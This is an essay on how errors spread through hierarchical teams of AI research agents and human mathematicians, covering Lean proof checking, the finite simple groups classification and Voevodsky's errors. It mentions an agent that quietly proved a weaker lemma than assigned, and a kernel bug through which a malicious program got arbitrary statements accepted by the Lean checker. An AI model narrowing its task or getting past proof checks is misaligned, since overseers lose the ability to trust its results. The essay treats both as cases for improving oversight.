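# Error propagation and quality control in hierarchical teams of automated research agents

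## How large research problems are divided, and how one error spreads

An agent is an AI model that works on a task over many steps, using tools such as a shell, a file editor or a proof checker. In a hierarchical team of research agents, a lead agent splits a problem into parts, assigns them to other agents and assembles their results. Those agents may split their own parts again. Error propagation occurs when a mistake in one part carries into the results that depend on it. Quality control is whatever the team, or the people responsible for its work, do to prevent that.

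The people who check a team's work usually cannot read all of it. *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (Lu, Tjoa and Cirac, 2026) describes a team of agents that wrote about 62,000 lines of computer-checked mathematics to prove one theorem of quantum physics. The three physicists considered a direct audit of the proofs impractical, so they reviewed a 150-page outline in ordinary mathematical prose, which they had to go through six times.

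### Decomposition

Decomposition is the division of a problem into smaller problems whose answers together should settle it. In mathematics the smaller problems are mostly lemmas, intermediate statements that someone proves so that later proofs can rely on them. Take a theorem from a first course in number theory: infinitely many primes leave remainder 3 on division by 4. The first few are 3, 7, 11 and 19. To prove it, suppose that somebody offers a finite list and claims that it contains every such prime. Multiply the primes on the list together, call the product P, and let N be 4P − 1. The proof then needs three lemmas:

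- Lemma A: no prime on the list divides N.
- Lemma B: N leaves remainder 3 on division by 4.
- Lemma C: every positive whole number that leaves remainder 3 has a prime factor that leaves remainder 3.

Lemmas B and C imply that N has a prime factor of the right sort. Lemma A implies that this factor is not on the list, so the list was incomplete. (If the list is 3 and 7, then P is 21 and N is 83, which is itself a new prime of this sort.) Lemma C depends on lemma D, that every whole number above 1 is a product of primes, and lemma E, that a product of numbers which all leave remainder 1 also leaves remainder 1. A dependency graph shows which results rest on which others. This one has the theorem at the top, A, B and C below it, and D and E below C.

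A lead agent could give A, B and C to three agents, and the agent with C could hand D and E to two more. None of the five would need to know the whole argument. The mathematician Tao (2023) saw the same benefit in human projects that combine a written plan with the proof-checking language Lean, where contributors can prove a lemma without fully understanding the whole proof. AI models also need this division because, as Lu and colleagues point out, no model's context window (the fixed amount of text it can process at once) could hold their source papers, the growing outline and the expanding body of formal mathematics together.

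When a child agent reports back on lemma C, the parent agent that assigned it receives a statement of C and perhaps a summary of the proof. The parent does not normally receive the child's failed attempts, the special cases it tried, the step it found doubtful, or the proofs of D and E. According to Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, a sub-agent may typically use tens of thousands of tokens (word fragments) and return a summary of 1,000 to 2,000 tokens.

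Distillation loss is information that matters to the final result but is missing from the summary or statement passed up the hierarchy. It is hard to prevent because nobody knows at the time of writing what will matter. Anthropic warns that when agents condense their own working history, an overly aggressive summary can drop details whose importance appears only later. Bare statements leave out even more. *The Network Structure of Mathlib* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2026) extracted the dependency graph of Mathlib, the main shared library of mathematics in Lean, and found that 43.9% of the dependencies occur only in proofs, while 8.1% occur only in statements. A parent that reads only statements would miss much of what a result depends on.

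### Four kinds of error

A child may return a false statement. Suppose the team moves on to the sister theorem, that infinitely many primes leave remainder 1, and reuses the old plan with 1 in place of 3. Lemma C becomes the claim that every number above 1 with remainder 1 has a prime factor with remainder 1. This is false for 21, which is 3 × 7, because both factors leave remainder 3. The sister theorem is still true and can be proved another way, so checking only the final result would not expose the false lemma.

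A statement can also be true even though its proof is broken. *Some instructive mathematical errors* (Brent, 2021) describes Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof of the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours suffice for any map. The proof stood for 11 years before anyone noticed the mistake, and the first correct proof came only in 1976. Other broken proofs are much easier to fix. An error is local if experts can repair it with known methods and the final result stays the same. It can be hard to tell at first whether an error is local. When Nick Katz, a referee, found a gap in Andrew Wiles's 1993 proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, Wiles and Richard Taylor were close to giving up before they found a way round it in September 1994.

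In other cases the statement is true and properly proved but does not fit its use. A child agent might prove lemma C only for numbers with exactly two prime factors, which is no help if N has five. Lu and colleagues had a similar problem with a theorem about a family of quantum states that physicists can normalize in either of two ways, though generally not in both at once. Early on, the agents assumed both normalizations. The resulting theorem was correct, but it held for a much smaller class of states than the physicists wanted, and by then many later lemmas depended on the extra assumption. Corrections of this sort took the most work of any in the project.

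Finally, a parent can combine correct parts into an invalid argument. For example, the child with lemma A might use N = 4P − 1, as planned, while the child with lemma B uses N = 4P + 3, which also leaves remainder 3. Each proves a true statement. One summary reads "no prime on the list divides N" and the other "N leaves remainder 3", and a parent that sees only the summaries will combine them. Yet for the list 3 and 7, 4P + 3 is 87, or 3 × 29, and its only prime factor with remainder 3 is the 3 already on the list, so the argument has produced no new prime with remainder 3. This is a small example of distillation loss, because both summaries left out the definition of N.

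### Chains, trees and reused lemmas

How far an error spreads depends on the shape of the dependency graph. In a chain, where every statement rests on the one before, a false first statement leaves all the others unsupported. In a tree, a false statement affects only the results that rest on it, directly or indirectly. If lemma E fails, C and the theorem lose their proofs, but A, B and D are unaffected.

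An error undermines fewer results in a tree than in a chain, and the difference grows with size. If a theorem rests on ten lemmas, each of those on ten more, and each of those on another ten, the tree has 1,111 statements, and an error in one of the bottom thousand undermines the three results above it. In a chain of 1,111 statements, an error in a random place undermines 555 on average. The top theorem loses its proof either way, but a tree preserves most of the other results and makes the error quicker to find. A missing part also leaves the theorem unproved, as mathematicians learned after announcing the classification of finite simple groups with a piece of the proof missing.

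An error in a lemma that many results reuse can reach theorems that have nothing else in common. Li and colleagues counted 308,129 items in Mathlib and 8.4 million dependencies between them, or about 27 per item. Reuse is very uneven, with 69,580 direct citations for the rule that everything equals itself.

In a team whose members are told to take each other's statements as given, a widely used lemma may well have a proof that only its author has verified. Wide use seems a better sign of correctness among mathematicians who reread what they cite. The mathematician Doron Zeilberger, in a remark that Cook passes on, calls most papers leaves in the web of knowledge, which nobody will use to prove anything else. The lemmas that people use again and again tend to have transparent proofs, and Cook adds that work with much built on it gets more scrutiny and is more likely to be correct.

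Even someone who rereads a proof closely can miss an error. In 2021 Brent received a preprint by Léo Agélas that claimed to prove the generalized Riemann hypothesis, a statement about the distribution of primes. Its central lemma extended a theorem from another author's refereed paper, and Agélas had worked through that paper's proof in detail and reused its argument. According to the theorem, two formulas are equal, but at s = 2 one gives about 1.2159 and the other about 1.2230, so the theorem is false. This short calculation exposed an error that both the journal's referees and Agélas had missed.

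*Errors in Proofs* (Lamport, 2019) comes closest to counting inherited errors. The computer scientist Leslie Lamport went through the reviews of published papers that the algebraist George Bergman, a careful reader, had written for *Mathematical Reviews*. Of the first 51 reviews, 17 reported errors, and eight of those reported incorrect results. In two of the eight, the theorems were wrong because they relied on other papers in the same small set. The sample covers one reviewer and mostly one branch of algebra, and Lamport used his own judgment to separate errors from misprints, but it shows that ordinary published papers do inherit errors.

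### The arithmetic of many lemmas

Suppose that a theorem needs 1,000 lemmas, that each is wrong with probability 0.1%, and that the errors are independent. The chance that all 1,000 are right is 0.999 multiplied by itself 1,000 times:

0.999^1000 ≈ 0.37

So work that is 99.9% reliable lemma by lemma gives a fully correct whole only about 37% of the time. Now add a check that catches 90% of the errors, and suppose that the team corrects every error it catches. The chance of an error in any one lemma falls to 0.01%, and 0.9999^1000 is about 0.90. One fairly good check turns a probable failure into a probable success. The gain does not last if the project grows, however: with 10,000 lemmas and the same check, the figure is back at 37%. (A second check helps only to the extent that it catches what the first one missed.)

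The model overstates the risk in one respect, because it treats every error as fatal. Across all 84 of Bergman's reviews, Lamport found 28 that reported errors and only 11 that reported incorrect results. If the same proportion of errors in lemmas produced false statements, the chance that all 1,000 statements are true would be about two thirds before any checking. *The Existential Risk of Math Errors* likewise finds flawed proofs of true claims much more common than false claims, though it concedes that its evidence is anecdotal.

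The other doubtful assumption is that errors are independent. Suppose that the 1,000 lemmas fall into ten groups of 100, that each group uses one shared definition, and that the only possible error is a wrong definition, again with probability 0.1%. The average number of wrong lemmas is still one. The chance that everything is right rises to 0.999^10, or 99%, but in the remaining 1% of cases at least 100 lemmas fail together. A checker that works from the same wrong definition will pass all 100, so the 90% catch rate no longer applies. Errors that two workers or checkers tend to make together are called correlated errors, and they make a second check less useful than it seems. The doubled normalization in the physics project was similar, since many lemmas relied on one early assumption and each was correct given that assumption.

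### What a proof checker guarantees

A formal proof is written so that a computer can check every step. The idea is about a century old. *Can AI truly prove anything?* (Nesterov, 2026) gives David Hilbert's definition of a proof as a list of formal statements, each of which is either an axiom of logic or follows from two earlier statements, X and "X implies the new statement". Mathematicians accepted this definition but kept writing proofs in prose because formal proofs are very long. Proof assistants such as Lean make formal proofs practical. Lean's core program, called the kernel, accepts or rejects each proof.

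In the example with the primes, the kernel would reject any supposed proof of the false lemma about remainder 1, and any proof of D with a gap. It would also catch the confusion over N, because 4P − 1 and 4P + 3 are different expressions and Lean does not accept one in place of the other. A lemma too narrow for its purpose fails when the parent tries to apply it. The kernel cannot detect a mismatch between the top-level theorem it has accepted and the theorem that people wanted.

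The guarantee depends on what the proof assumes. Lean allows a placeholder, "sorry", for a missing proof, and the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* notes that the editor will show a theorem as proved even if something it depends on still contains one. A separate command lists every assumption behind a theorem, including any such placeholder. The system in *Beyond the Library* (2026) formalizes research papers and deliberately declares the earlier results they cite as axioms, so it checks only the new contribution, much as peer review does. It still found a gap in a published proof from a leading computer science conference.

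The manual recommends a tool named Comparator for proofs from untrusted sources, including AI-generated proofs that nobody has reviewed. Someone writes the theorem's statement separately, and Comparator tests whether the submission proves exactly that statement. The software itself can still have bugs. In July 2026 the developers fixed a kernel bug that, according to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), let a malicious program get any statement accepted, even through Comparator. An AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture had exposed the bug, according to the developers' account quoted in skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. Ordinary use of Lean did not trigger it, and the fix came within an hour of the report. The risk is small compared with the error rates of human referees.

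A larger problem is statement fidelity, which is whether a formal statement means what the people relying on it think it means. The best figures come from *Formal Conjectures* (2026), which describes a library of 7,559 mathematical statements in Lean that Google DeepMind maintains. Contributors have fixed 291 unfaithful statements, about one for every 26 in the library, although human experts review every contribution. Some were translation errors. Others arose because the informal text left out a condition that specialists take for granted, or because the source itself was wrong. The maintainers regularly run automated provers on the whole library, and the resulting proofs and disproofs mostly reveal unfaithful statements.

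One in 26 is far worse than the 0.1% in the arithmetic above, but it isn't a fair estimate for lemmas inside a finished proof. Most of the library's statements have no formal proof attached, which makes them the hardest kind to get right. In a finished proof, a wrongly stated lemma usually comes to light when the next step fails. No step follows the final theorem, so people have to read it to check that it is stated correctly.

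A proof that the kernel accepts is not necessarily useful or readable. In *Sorries Are Not the Hard Part* (Ilin and Nugent, 2026), an agent formalized a graduate-level theorem of algebraic geometry from a textbook proof, using about 5,000 lines of code. An expert reviewed the code as a contribution to a shared library and judged only one of the agent's 62 definitions properly made. In several places the agent had set out to prove that x = y, but proved only "if x = 0 then y = 0" after noticing that the rest of the argument needed nothing more. The weaker lemma is enough for this proof but of little use to anyone else. Importance is also a matter of human judgment. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tests AI systems on 68 open problems that Bloom picked by hand from a collection of 652, because the problems in it differ so much in interest and difficulty.

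### The verification bottleneck

The verification bottleneck occurs when a team produces results faster than anyone can check them. Proofs in ordinary prose soon cause one. Adamczewski and Bloom describe the second round of First Proof, a project that gives AI systems unpublished research problems. Thirty expert referees examined 39 submissions, with two or three referees on each, and the organizers would have to repeat the effort for every new system. Mohammed Abouzaid, a Stanford mathematician on the First Proof team, told Scientific American, in *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, that the first round had shown how difficult checking can be. The models made mistakes that no person who understood the vocabulary would make, so a referee's sense of where to look for errors was unreliable.

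Formal proof relieves people of most of this work, but they still have to check the statements. Lu and colleagues report that longer proofs did not require more supervision, because Lean checked them. In each of their six reviews, they still found 10 to 30 problems, mainly missing hypotheses, mismatched definitions and claims that were too general. They also found that the outline they were reading no longer matched the code in places, because agents had edited one without the other. In some of those places the formal statement was right and the outline was wrong, so a supervisor could have approved a description of a theorem that the team had not proved.

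### What mathematics can show about other research

Mathematics is a good place to study these problems because its dependencies are unusually explicit. A published proof names at least its main lemmas, and a formal proof records every premise. Mathematical errors can also usually be settled. For example, the number 21 is a counterexample to the false lemma about remainders. One exception is Shinichi Mochizuki's 2012 proof of the abc conjecture, a claim about sums of whole numbers. Brent could say only that its status was unclear, because Mochizuki stood by it in 2021 and other experts did not consider it a proof. But for most errors in the record, we know what was wrong, how long the error lasted and who found it.

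The record includes only errors that someone has found. Some went unnoticed for years even while other researchers were using the work. Brent published an analysis of a standard algorithm in 1976, and several later papers cited it. Its errors came to light in 1997, when Donald Knuth was revising a textbook.

In the natural sciences, as Nesterov remarks, the truth of a result depends on believing that somebody did an experiment correctly, and no kernel can rerun the experiment. A contaminated dataset or a mistaken measurement yields a plausible number that no counterexample exposes, and the papers that use the number may not mention where it came from. Such errors should be harder to find and slower to trace than errors in proofs. But an empirical conclusion often has several lines of evidence behind it and can survive the loss of one, whereas a proof that needs 1,000 lemmas fails if any of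 them is false. The 37% figure would therefore exaggerate the fragility of a medical finding that five laboratories had reached by different methods, though not by much if all five had used the same faulty instrument.

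## The classification of finite simple groups: a proof announced with a piece missing

More than a hundred mathematicians proved the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem of algebra, mostly between 1950 and the early 1980s. They divided the problem into cases, worked on them separately and combined the results, so the project resembles a hierarchical team of agents more than most mathematics does. Daniel Gorenstein, who did the most to organize it, wrote in a 1982 book that the proof had been complete since February 1981. But one large case was unfinished, and a full proof of it appeared only in 2004.

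### The theorem

Mathematicians use groups to describe symmetry. A square has eight symmetries: four rotations, including the one that leaves everything in place, and four reflections. Doing any two in a row has the same effect as one of the eight. In general, a group is a set with a rule for combining two elements that meets four conditions. Combining two elements always gives an element of the set, (a · b) · c always equals a · (b · c), one element changes nothing when combined with any other, and every element has an inverse that undoes it.

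Finite groups are built from simple groups in roughly the way that whole numbers are built from primes. A subgroup N is normal if g · n · g⁻¹ lies in N for every n in N and every g in the whole group, and a group is simple if its only normal subgroups are the one-element group and the group itself. The theorem gives a complete list. In the form used by Solomon, in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups*, a 2018 progress report by one of the participants, every finite simple group is one of the following:

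- a cyclic group of prime order, such as the five rotations of a regular pentagon;
- an alternating group of degree at least 5, which consists of half the rearrangements of five or more objects (the smallest has 60 elements);
- a group of Lie type, which belongs to one of several infinite families, most of them made of matrices;
- one of 26 "sporadic" groups that belong to no family and range in size from 7,920 elements to about 8 × 10^53.

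The hardest part is showing that the list is complete. Mathematicians assume that some finite simple group is not on the list and study the smallest such group. Any smaller simple group involved in its structure must then be on the list, which makes the analysis much easier. They divide the possibilities into cases and must show in each case that the group is on the list after all.

An unproved case therefore leaves room for an unknown group, which could also create gaps in the other cases. The theorems about those cases assume that all the smaller simple groups are known. If the unproved case did contain an unknown group, the theorems would still be true, but they would no longer apply to any larger group built partly from it.

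Much other mathematics now depends on the list. In a 2004 article excerpted in MacTutor's *Classification of the Finite Simple Groups*, the group theorist Michael Aschbacher wrote that almost none of the major problems in finite group theory from before 1980 were still open. Mathematicians usually solve such a problem by reducing it to a question about simple groups and then going through the list. If a group were missing from the list, a result proved this way could be false.

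### How the work was divided

In *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups*, Gorenstein (1978) told the International Congress of Mathematicians that the final proof would fill at least 5,000 journal pages and that about 80% of them already existed. When he announced the completed proof, he put it at 300 to 500 papers and 5,000 to 10,000 pages. By 1994 the estimate was 10,000 to 15,000 pages. In *Group Knowledge and Mathematical Collaboration*, Habgood-Coote and Tanswell (2021) take the vagueness of these figures as a sign that even Gorenstein was far from understanding the whole proof. If the best-informed person could not tell within a couple of hundred how many papers the proof contained, nobody had a complete record of which results depended on which.

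Participants and historians describe the project's management differently. Drawing on a 2012 history by Alma Steingart, Habgood-Coote and Tanswell describe a decentralized network with no managers and no clearing house for results. Gorenstein came closest to managing it, with a 16-step plan for the remaining work. Remmert and Waldecker, in *Big mathematics* (2026), give him a larger role. According to the participants, he assigned tasks and tracked progress, and people called him the project's "CEO" or "godfather". He presented his plan in Chicago in 1972, setting out which cases published papers already covered, which were wide open, where he had an idea and where he expected difficulties.

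The two accounts are compatible if Gorenstein could assign cases but could not make anyone finish one. According to Solomon's *On Finite Simple Groups and Their Classification* (1995), several important points of the plan were obsolete within months, and no other leading group theorist in 1972 expected to see the proof finished in the 20th century. By 1976 almost everyone thought the problem was essentially solved. At a conference in Duluth that year, a handful of people had taken on all the remaining major pieces. Geoff Mason had the quasithin case.

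Most of the contributors knew each other. Many had met during a special year on group theory in Chicago in 1960–61, and they went on to exchange preprints, techniques and graduate students. Steingart found that mathematicians outside this circle had trouble contributing systematically. New ideas spread quickly within the circle, but the people best able to judge a proof were few, busy with their own cases and often close to its author.

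### Proofs that reviewers had not followed

The papers were exceptionally long. The first major one, a 1963 proof by Walter Feit and John Thompson that every simple group outside the cyclic family has an even number of elements, was 255 pages. In 1970 Jonathan Alperin, Richard Brauer and Gorenstein published a paper of about 260 pages. Paul Fong, a former student of Brauer, reviewed it for *Mathematical Reviews* and admitted that "he has neither read nor followed all of the details". Gorenstein made a similar admission about a 1969 paper by John Walter, blaming its heavy notation and its style. In a 1981 interview he recalled, "I said I couldn't. Neither could the referee."

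Such reviews appear after publication, so they do not decide whether a journal accepts a paper. But Gorenstein's remark suggests that the referee, whose job was to decide, had done no better. The results entered the proof anyway. Steingart's explanation is that personal trust and reputation partly replaced checking. A good reputation is some evidence that a proof is sound, because careful authors make fewer mistakes, but it is weak evidence about any particular page. Walter's papers remained part of the proof even though he was known for making small errors.

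Readers more or less kept up with the papers that came out between 1960 and 1975. Solomon recalls that individuals and seminar groups made serious efforts to digest most of them. Then at least 3,000 pages of dense preprints arrived between 1976 and 1980, more than the field could absorb. This verification bottleneck came in the last years of the project, when contributors were finishing the remaining cases and were most eager to be done.

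### The quasithin case

The classification sorts all the simple groups except the cyclic ones into four classes: small odd, large odd, small even and large even. For groups of matrices, "odd" and "even" refer to the number of elements in the number system the entries come from, and "small" and "large" refer roughly to the size of the matrices. The definitions used in the proof must also make sense for an unknown group, so they are based on certain subgroups instead. If Q is a subgroup with 2, 4, 8 or some higher power of 2 elements, the elements g for which g · Q · g⁻¹ = Q form a subgroup called 2-local. The quasithin groups are the groups of even type in which no 2-local subgroup contains three independent, commuting elements of the same odd prime order.

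Small groups are harder to deal with than large ones. Solomon explains that one of the main general methods fails in these narrow cases, so the analysis becomes long and delicate. Tanaka (2014), in *Interaction between lights and shadows for the quasithin groups*, points out that several of the sporadic groups are quasithin. If the list was missing a sporadic group, the quasithin groups were a likely place to find it.

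Mason announced the classification of these groups in about 1980. His proof was a typescript of some 800 pages, which he slowly gave out in sections to a few people and never published. Habgood-Coote and Tanswell call the basis for the 1981 announcement a faulty proof sketch. That description is a little unfair to such a long work, but it is right about the status of the case. The proof was an unchecked lemma, meaning that others relied on it but only its author had verified it.

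Mason had understandable reasons for abandoning a paper that was almost complete. David Goldschmidt had introduced the amalgam method, and others were using it to write what Solomon calls beautiful papers. Mason thought it was better than his own approach and would soon lead to a new proof of the quasithin theorem. Nobody produced that proof, and since everyone regarded the theorem as established, filling in the details would have earned little credit.

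In 1989, eight years after the date Gorenstein had given for the classification's completion, somebody noticed that Mason's manuscript left certain small subcases untreated. Aschbacher wrote a supplement and distributed it in 1992. It began where the manuscript ended and assumed the results that Mason said he had proved. Aschbacher had read the manuscript only superficially, and it seemed to him that lemmas were missing even from the part it covered. So the repair relied on the same unchecked work as the original. In 1995 Solomon still described the combined Mason–Aschbacher proof as needing further editing.

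Aschbacher and Stephen Smith started again in January 1996. *Quasithin Groups* (1998) gives their aim as a new and more general classification. Their two volumes, about 1,200 pages in all, came out in 2004. Ronan reports in *The Classification* that they found no new simple group. The page count overstates the size of Mason's gap, because Aschbacher and Smith proved a broader theorem than he had needed, but the work still took seven years, according to the magazine *Plus*. *Plus* also quotes Aschbacher as saying that, to his knowledge, the last gap was now closed, and that "for the moment" the classification could be regarded as a theorem.

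The qualification was wise, because in 2008 Koichiro Harada and Solomon published a proof of another case that the original authors had left out. The case involved covering groups of M22, one of the sporadic groups discovered in the 19th century. Covering groups are larger groups closely tied to a given one, and a number called the Schur multiplier determines how many a simple group has. A published calculation had put the multiplier of M22 at 6 instead of 12, so the list of covering groups to consider was too short. Pierre Mazet corrected the number in 1979, before Gorenstein's announcement, but the case was missing for almost 30 more years. Again no new simple group turned up. The error came from the inherited number, not from the arguments about the covers on the list. With a dependency graph, somebody could have looked up every result that used the old value as soon as Mazet corrected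 it.

### Were the errors local?

Group theorists never claimed that the proof was free of mistakes. Gorenstein wrote that many of the papers were known to contain a considerable number of "local" errors, most of which could be fixed on the spot. Feit wrote in 1983 that most experts expected any remaining errors to be minor or repairable with the methods developed for the classification, and expected none to lead to a new simple group. Aschbacher (2005), in *Highly complex proofs and implications of such proofs*, considers it impossible to write out a very long and complicated argument without error. If he is right, requiring error-free papers would rule out proofs of this size.

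Steingart argues that the group theorists had changed their definition of a proof to allow for local errors. Habgood-Coote and Tanswell call the new standard fixability, meaning that experts in the field could easily correct all of a proof's errors without substantial new mathematics. The classification covers too many areas for any single expert to repair, so it was fixable only by the group theorists collectively. One of Habgood-Coote and Tanswell's objections is that nobody has specified which errors count as local, so a sceptic can say that calling an error local just plays it down.

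The record mostly supports the group theorists. In his 2004 article, Aschbacher said that mathematicians had found several gaps over the previous 20 years and quickly closed most of them. The one exception he named, the quasithin gap, had presented serious difficulties. Like a local error, it left the final result unchanged, but two of the leading experts needed years of work and a new proof to close it.

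The gap also looked local at first. In 1989 the known problem was a few small subcases, and by 1992 a supplement had dealt with them. The larger problem became clear only when somebody tried to turn the manuscript into a complete proof. Calling an error local before repairing it is a forecast, and here the forecast was wrong. Such forecasts are probably least reliable for work that few people have read, because it may contain other errors that nobody has noticed.

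### "Surely someone would have noticed"

The other defence of the classification was the number of people involved. Gorenstein argued that so many had worked on simple groups for 15 years, often from very different perspectives, that they could not all have overlooked a significant possibility. Steingart describes similar reasoning about the proof, that someone would surely have noticed a serious error by now.

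People reason like this all the time, and often rightly. Most of us know that no war broke out this morning between two major powers, because we would have heard. The philosopher Sanford Goldberg has set out five conditions under which such a belief amounts to knowledge, and Habgood-Coote and Tanswell apply them to the classification. Applied to the quasithin case as it stood in 1981, they give a mixed result:

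- *Somebody is disposed to report a problem.* This was only partly true. A mathematician who finds an error usually writes to the author, and journals do not publish errors systematically. Mason, who knew the manuscript best, was losing interest in finishing it.
- *That person is reliable on the subject.* The group theorists were excellent mathematicians, but they could not reliably find gaps in a typescript that few of them had and fewer had studied.
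- *Enough time has passed for a problem to come to light.* It had not. Many of the results were still in preprint, and the gap took another eight years to surface.
- *No report has arrived.* This was true until 1989.
- *A report would have reached the person relying on the theorem.* It probably would have reached someone inside the circle. Mathematicians in other fields depended on colleagues and general journals, and the public on science journalism.

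Habgood-Coote and Tanswell conclude that group theorists in 1980 may have been justified in believing the proof had no serious errors, but could not have known it. They allow that specialists may know it today, if people kept reading the long papers and were willing to make mistakes public.

The original argument was weak because it relied on the number of people in the field rather than the number who had read each proof. Suppose a long proof has a 10% chance of containing a serious gap. If there is a 90% chance that readers would have reported such a gap by now, their silence reduces the chance of a gap to about 1%. If hardly anyone has read the proof and the chance of a report is only 10%, silence reduces the chance of a gap only to about 9%. A hundred experts who each assume that somebody else has read the typescript add no evidence that the proof is sound. A team of a thousand agents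 would be in the same position if its members had instructions to accept each other's lemmas.

Heavy use of the theorem did not expose the gap either. Cook suggested (Section 1) that work gets more scrutiny when much is built on it. Much was built on the classification after 1981, but the people using it needed only the list of groups. Solomon told Scientific American (2015) that most people treat the theorem "like a black box". Someone using the list would never notice a missing argument, and would notice a missing group only if it caused a contradiction somewhere else.

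### No new group has appeared

The lack of new discoveries is much better evidence that the list of finite simple groups is complete than that the proof was. A new simple group would have been a major discovery, so anyone who found one had strong reason to publish. Mathematicians discovered 21 of the sporadic groups between 1965 and 1975, often as predictions that were confirmed years later, and nobody has found another since. Aschbacher and Smith worked through the quasithin case in detail and found no new groups, and neither did Harada and Solomon in the case they studied. The mathematicians who trusted the result in 1981 were right about it, even though they were wrong about the state of the proof, and people who used the list in 1985 have had no reason to withdraw their work because of the gap.

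There are two reasons for caution. First, few people look for something that a theorem rules out, so the search since 1981 has been less intense than the number of years suggests. Second, the discoveries were unsystematic. According to an anecdote of Solomon's that Steingart reports, Goldschmidt asked Thompson whether he would ever find the one group that the classification had missed if St Peter would not let him into heaven without it. Thompson answered, "Absolutely not."

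Ronan quotes a related worry, that somebody working on the classification may have "disproved" a group that really exists because they had no strong belief that it did. A mathematician trying to rule out a case expects to reach a contradiction. A slip in the argument can easily produce one, and the mathematician then has no reason to look for a mistake. Someone trying to construct the group would be more likely to catch the slip, because they would not want a contradiction. Checkers who share the author's expectation will tend to miss the same slip, and adding more of them would not remove these correlated errors.

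### The second-generation proof

In 1982 Gorenstein, Richard Lyons and Solomon began to rewrite the proof in one place. The original was scattered over hundreds of articles, some of which cited other articles that never appeared. The new version is to rest on a short, explicit list of background results. Gorenstein also wanted it to remove local errors, use later ideas to improve earlier papers and show how the parts fit together. In effect, the three were building by hand a dependency graph, a record of which results relied on which, that the original proof lacked.

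The rewriting has taken much longer than they hoped, and has now taken longer than the original project, which Gorenstein called the "Thirty Years' War". Gorenstein died in 1992. Six volumes came out between 1994 and 2005, and the seventh and eighth in 2018. That year Solomon expected twelve volumes and hoped to finish by 2023, but the ninth came out in 2021 and only the tenth in 2023. The expected length has grown too. In 1994 it was 3,000 to 4,000 pages, and *Rewriting the enormous theorem* (Thomas, 2015) gives 6,000 or 7,000.

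One of the unfinished parts is a gap between the work of two careful teams. In their first volume, Gorenstein, Lyons and Solomon defined the small even case slightly more broadly than usual, expecting whoever solved the quasithin problem to cover the extra groups. Aschbacher and Smith understandably kept to the original boundary, although they adopted the newer, broader notion of even type. That left part of a neighbouring case for somebody else to prove. In 2018 Solomon listed it as the problem that most affected the completion date. A child agent can create the same kind of gap by proving a lemma that is true but too narrow for its purpose. In this case everyone knew about the gap because both teams had written down exactly what they were proving.

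The new proof rechecks much of the classification, but not all of it. Lyons (2019) lists the Feit–Thompson theorem and the Aschbacher–Smith classification of quasithin groups among the background results that the proof takes as given, so any error in those works would carry over. The second-generation volumes also have their own errata page. A third-generation programme that mainly uses the amalgam method, described in notes by pqnelson, could provide a more independent check, because a proof by a different method is less likely to repeat an old mistake than a careful rewriting of the same argument.

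Some mathematicians want more than a rewritten proof. Kevin Buzzard, who works on formal proof, has cited the classification as an example of mathematics that depends on unnamed experts who can tell which papers to trust. Habgood-Coote and Tanswell think he is entitled to raise the concern, but they defend the classification as a proof that a community can know even if no individual does. In their view, the group theorists between them understood every part, and some understood how the parts fitted together. That describes the situation after 2004 well enough, but in 1981 part of the proof was missing and nobody was in a position to see it.

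### Knowledge that nobody wrote down

Errors in the proof can be fixed only if there are people able to fix them. Gorenstein warned in 1983 that the proof could gradually be lost to living mathematics without a coherent account of the whole. Smith repeated the point in 2015, when most of the participants were old: "We could die, or we could retire, or we could forget." Steingart calls the danger "uninvention", a term from a study of whether the world could lose the ability to build nuclear weapons.

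Some of what the specialists knew could be lost. They counted some theorems as "well known" although no proof was in print, and the second-generation authors have made writing these down one of their tasks. It is harder to preserve the specialists' sense of how the parts fit together, which techniques work where, and which papers to read with suspicion. A written proof conveys some of this, but specialists passed on much of it in conversation and by supervising students. Without that knowledge, an error that an expert in 1980 could have fixed in an afternoon may become a research problem, even though the papers themselves have not changed.

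Not everyone thinks the danger is so close. A commenter on Plus, evidently Solomon, objects to the statement that nobody alive completely understands the proof. The commenter says that Thompson, Aschbacher and Lyons understand it at least as well as Gorenstein did, and that Smith, Solomon and probably several others understand it almost as well. In 2011 Aschbacher, Lyons, Smith and Solomon published an outline of the original proof for the next generation. But most of the people named in the comment had been working on the classification since the 1970s. In 2014 Tanaka found the Aschbacher–Smith proof conceptually easier than what came before, but doubted that it would enable more people to read and understand the whole proof.

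Agents lose this kind of knowledge much sooner. Group theorists who were unsure about a step in a 1970 paper could call its author ten years later. A child agent that returns a lemma and a short summary may keep nothing else once its task ends, so its report has to include whatever it knew about the weak points of its proof.

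## Errors in lemmas that others had built on: Voevodsky and Roby

Few people had read Mason's typescript on the quasithin groups, so it is not very surprising that its gap lasted. The errors in this section were in papers that specialists read, taught and cited. Vladimir Voevodsky, who won the 2002 Fields Medal for work in algebraic geometry, described two of his own in *The Origins and Motivations of Univalent Foundations*, a 2014 essay for the Institute for Advanced Study. The third error was in Norbert Roby's algebra of the 1960s, and mathematicians found it when they began writing a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean.

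| | Voevodsky's lemma | Kapranov–Voevodsky theorem | Roby's lemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry | 1992–93 | 1991 | 1965 |
| Reuse | Seminars and research from 1993 | Little after 1998 | Crystalline cohomology, from the 1970s |
| Detection | 1999–2000 | Counterexample in 1998, faulty step in 2020 | 2024 |
| Repair | Weaker lemma, in print in 2006 | None, as the theorem is false | Another proof, in an older book |

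### The lemma on presheaves with transfers

Motivic cohomology attaches algebraic invariants to the shapes that polynomial equations define. When Voevodsky began working on the subject around 1990, it was still largely a conjecture. Spencer Bloch had published a groundbreaking paper in 1986, but Andrei Suslin soon found a mistake in the proof of Lemma 1.1, which left almost all of the paper's claims without support. A new proof replaced one paragraph with thirty pages of complex argument. It became public only in 1993, and mathematicians took many more years to accept it.

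Voevodsky, Suslin and Eric Friedlander avoided Bloch's faulty lemma by relying on "Cohomological Theory of Presheaves with Transfers", which Voevodsky wrote at the Institute in 1992–93. The proof of a key lemma in that paper was also wrong. From 1993 several groups studied the paper in seminars and used it in their research without noticing the error.

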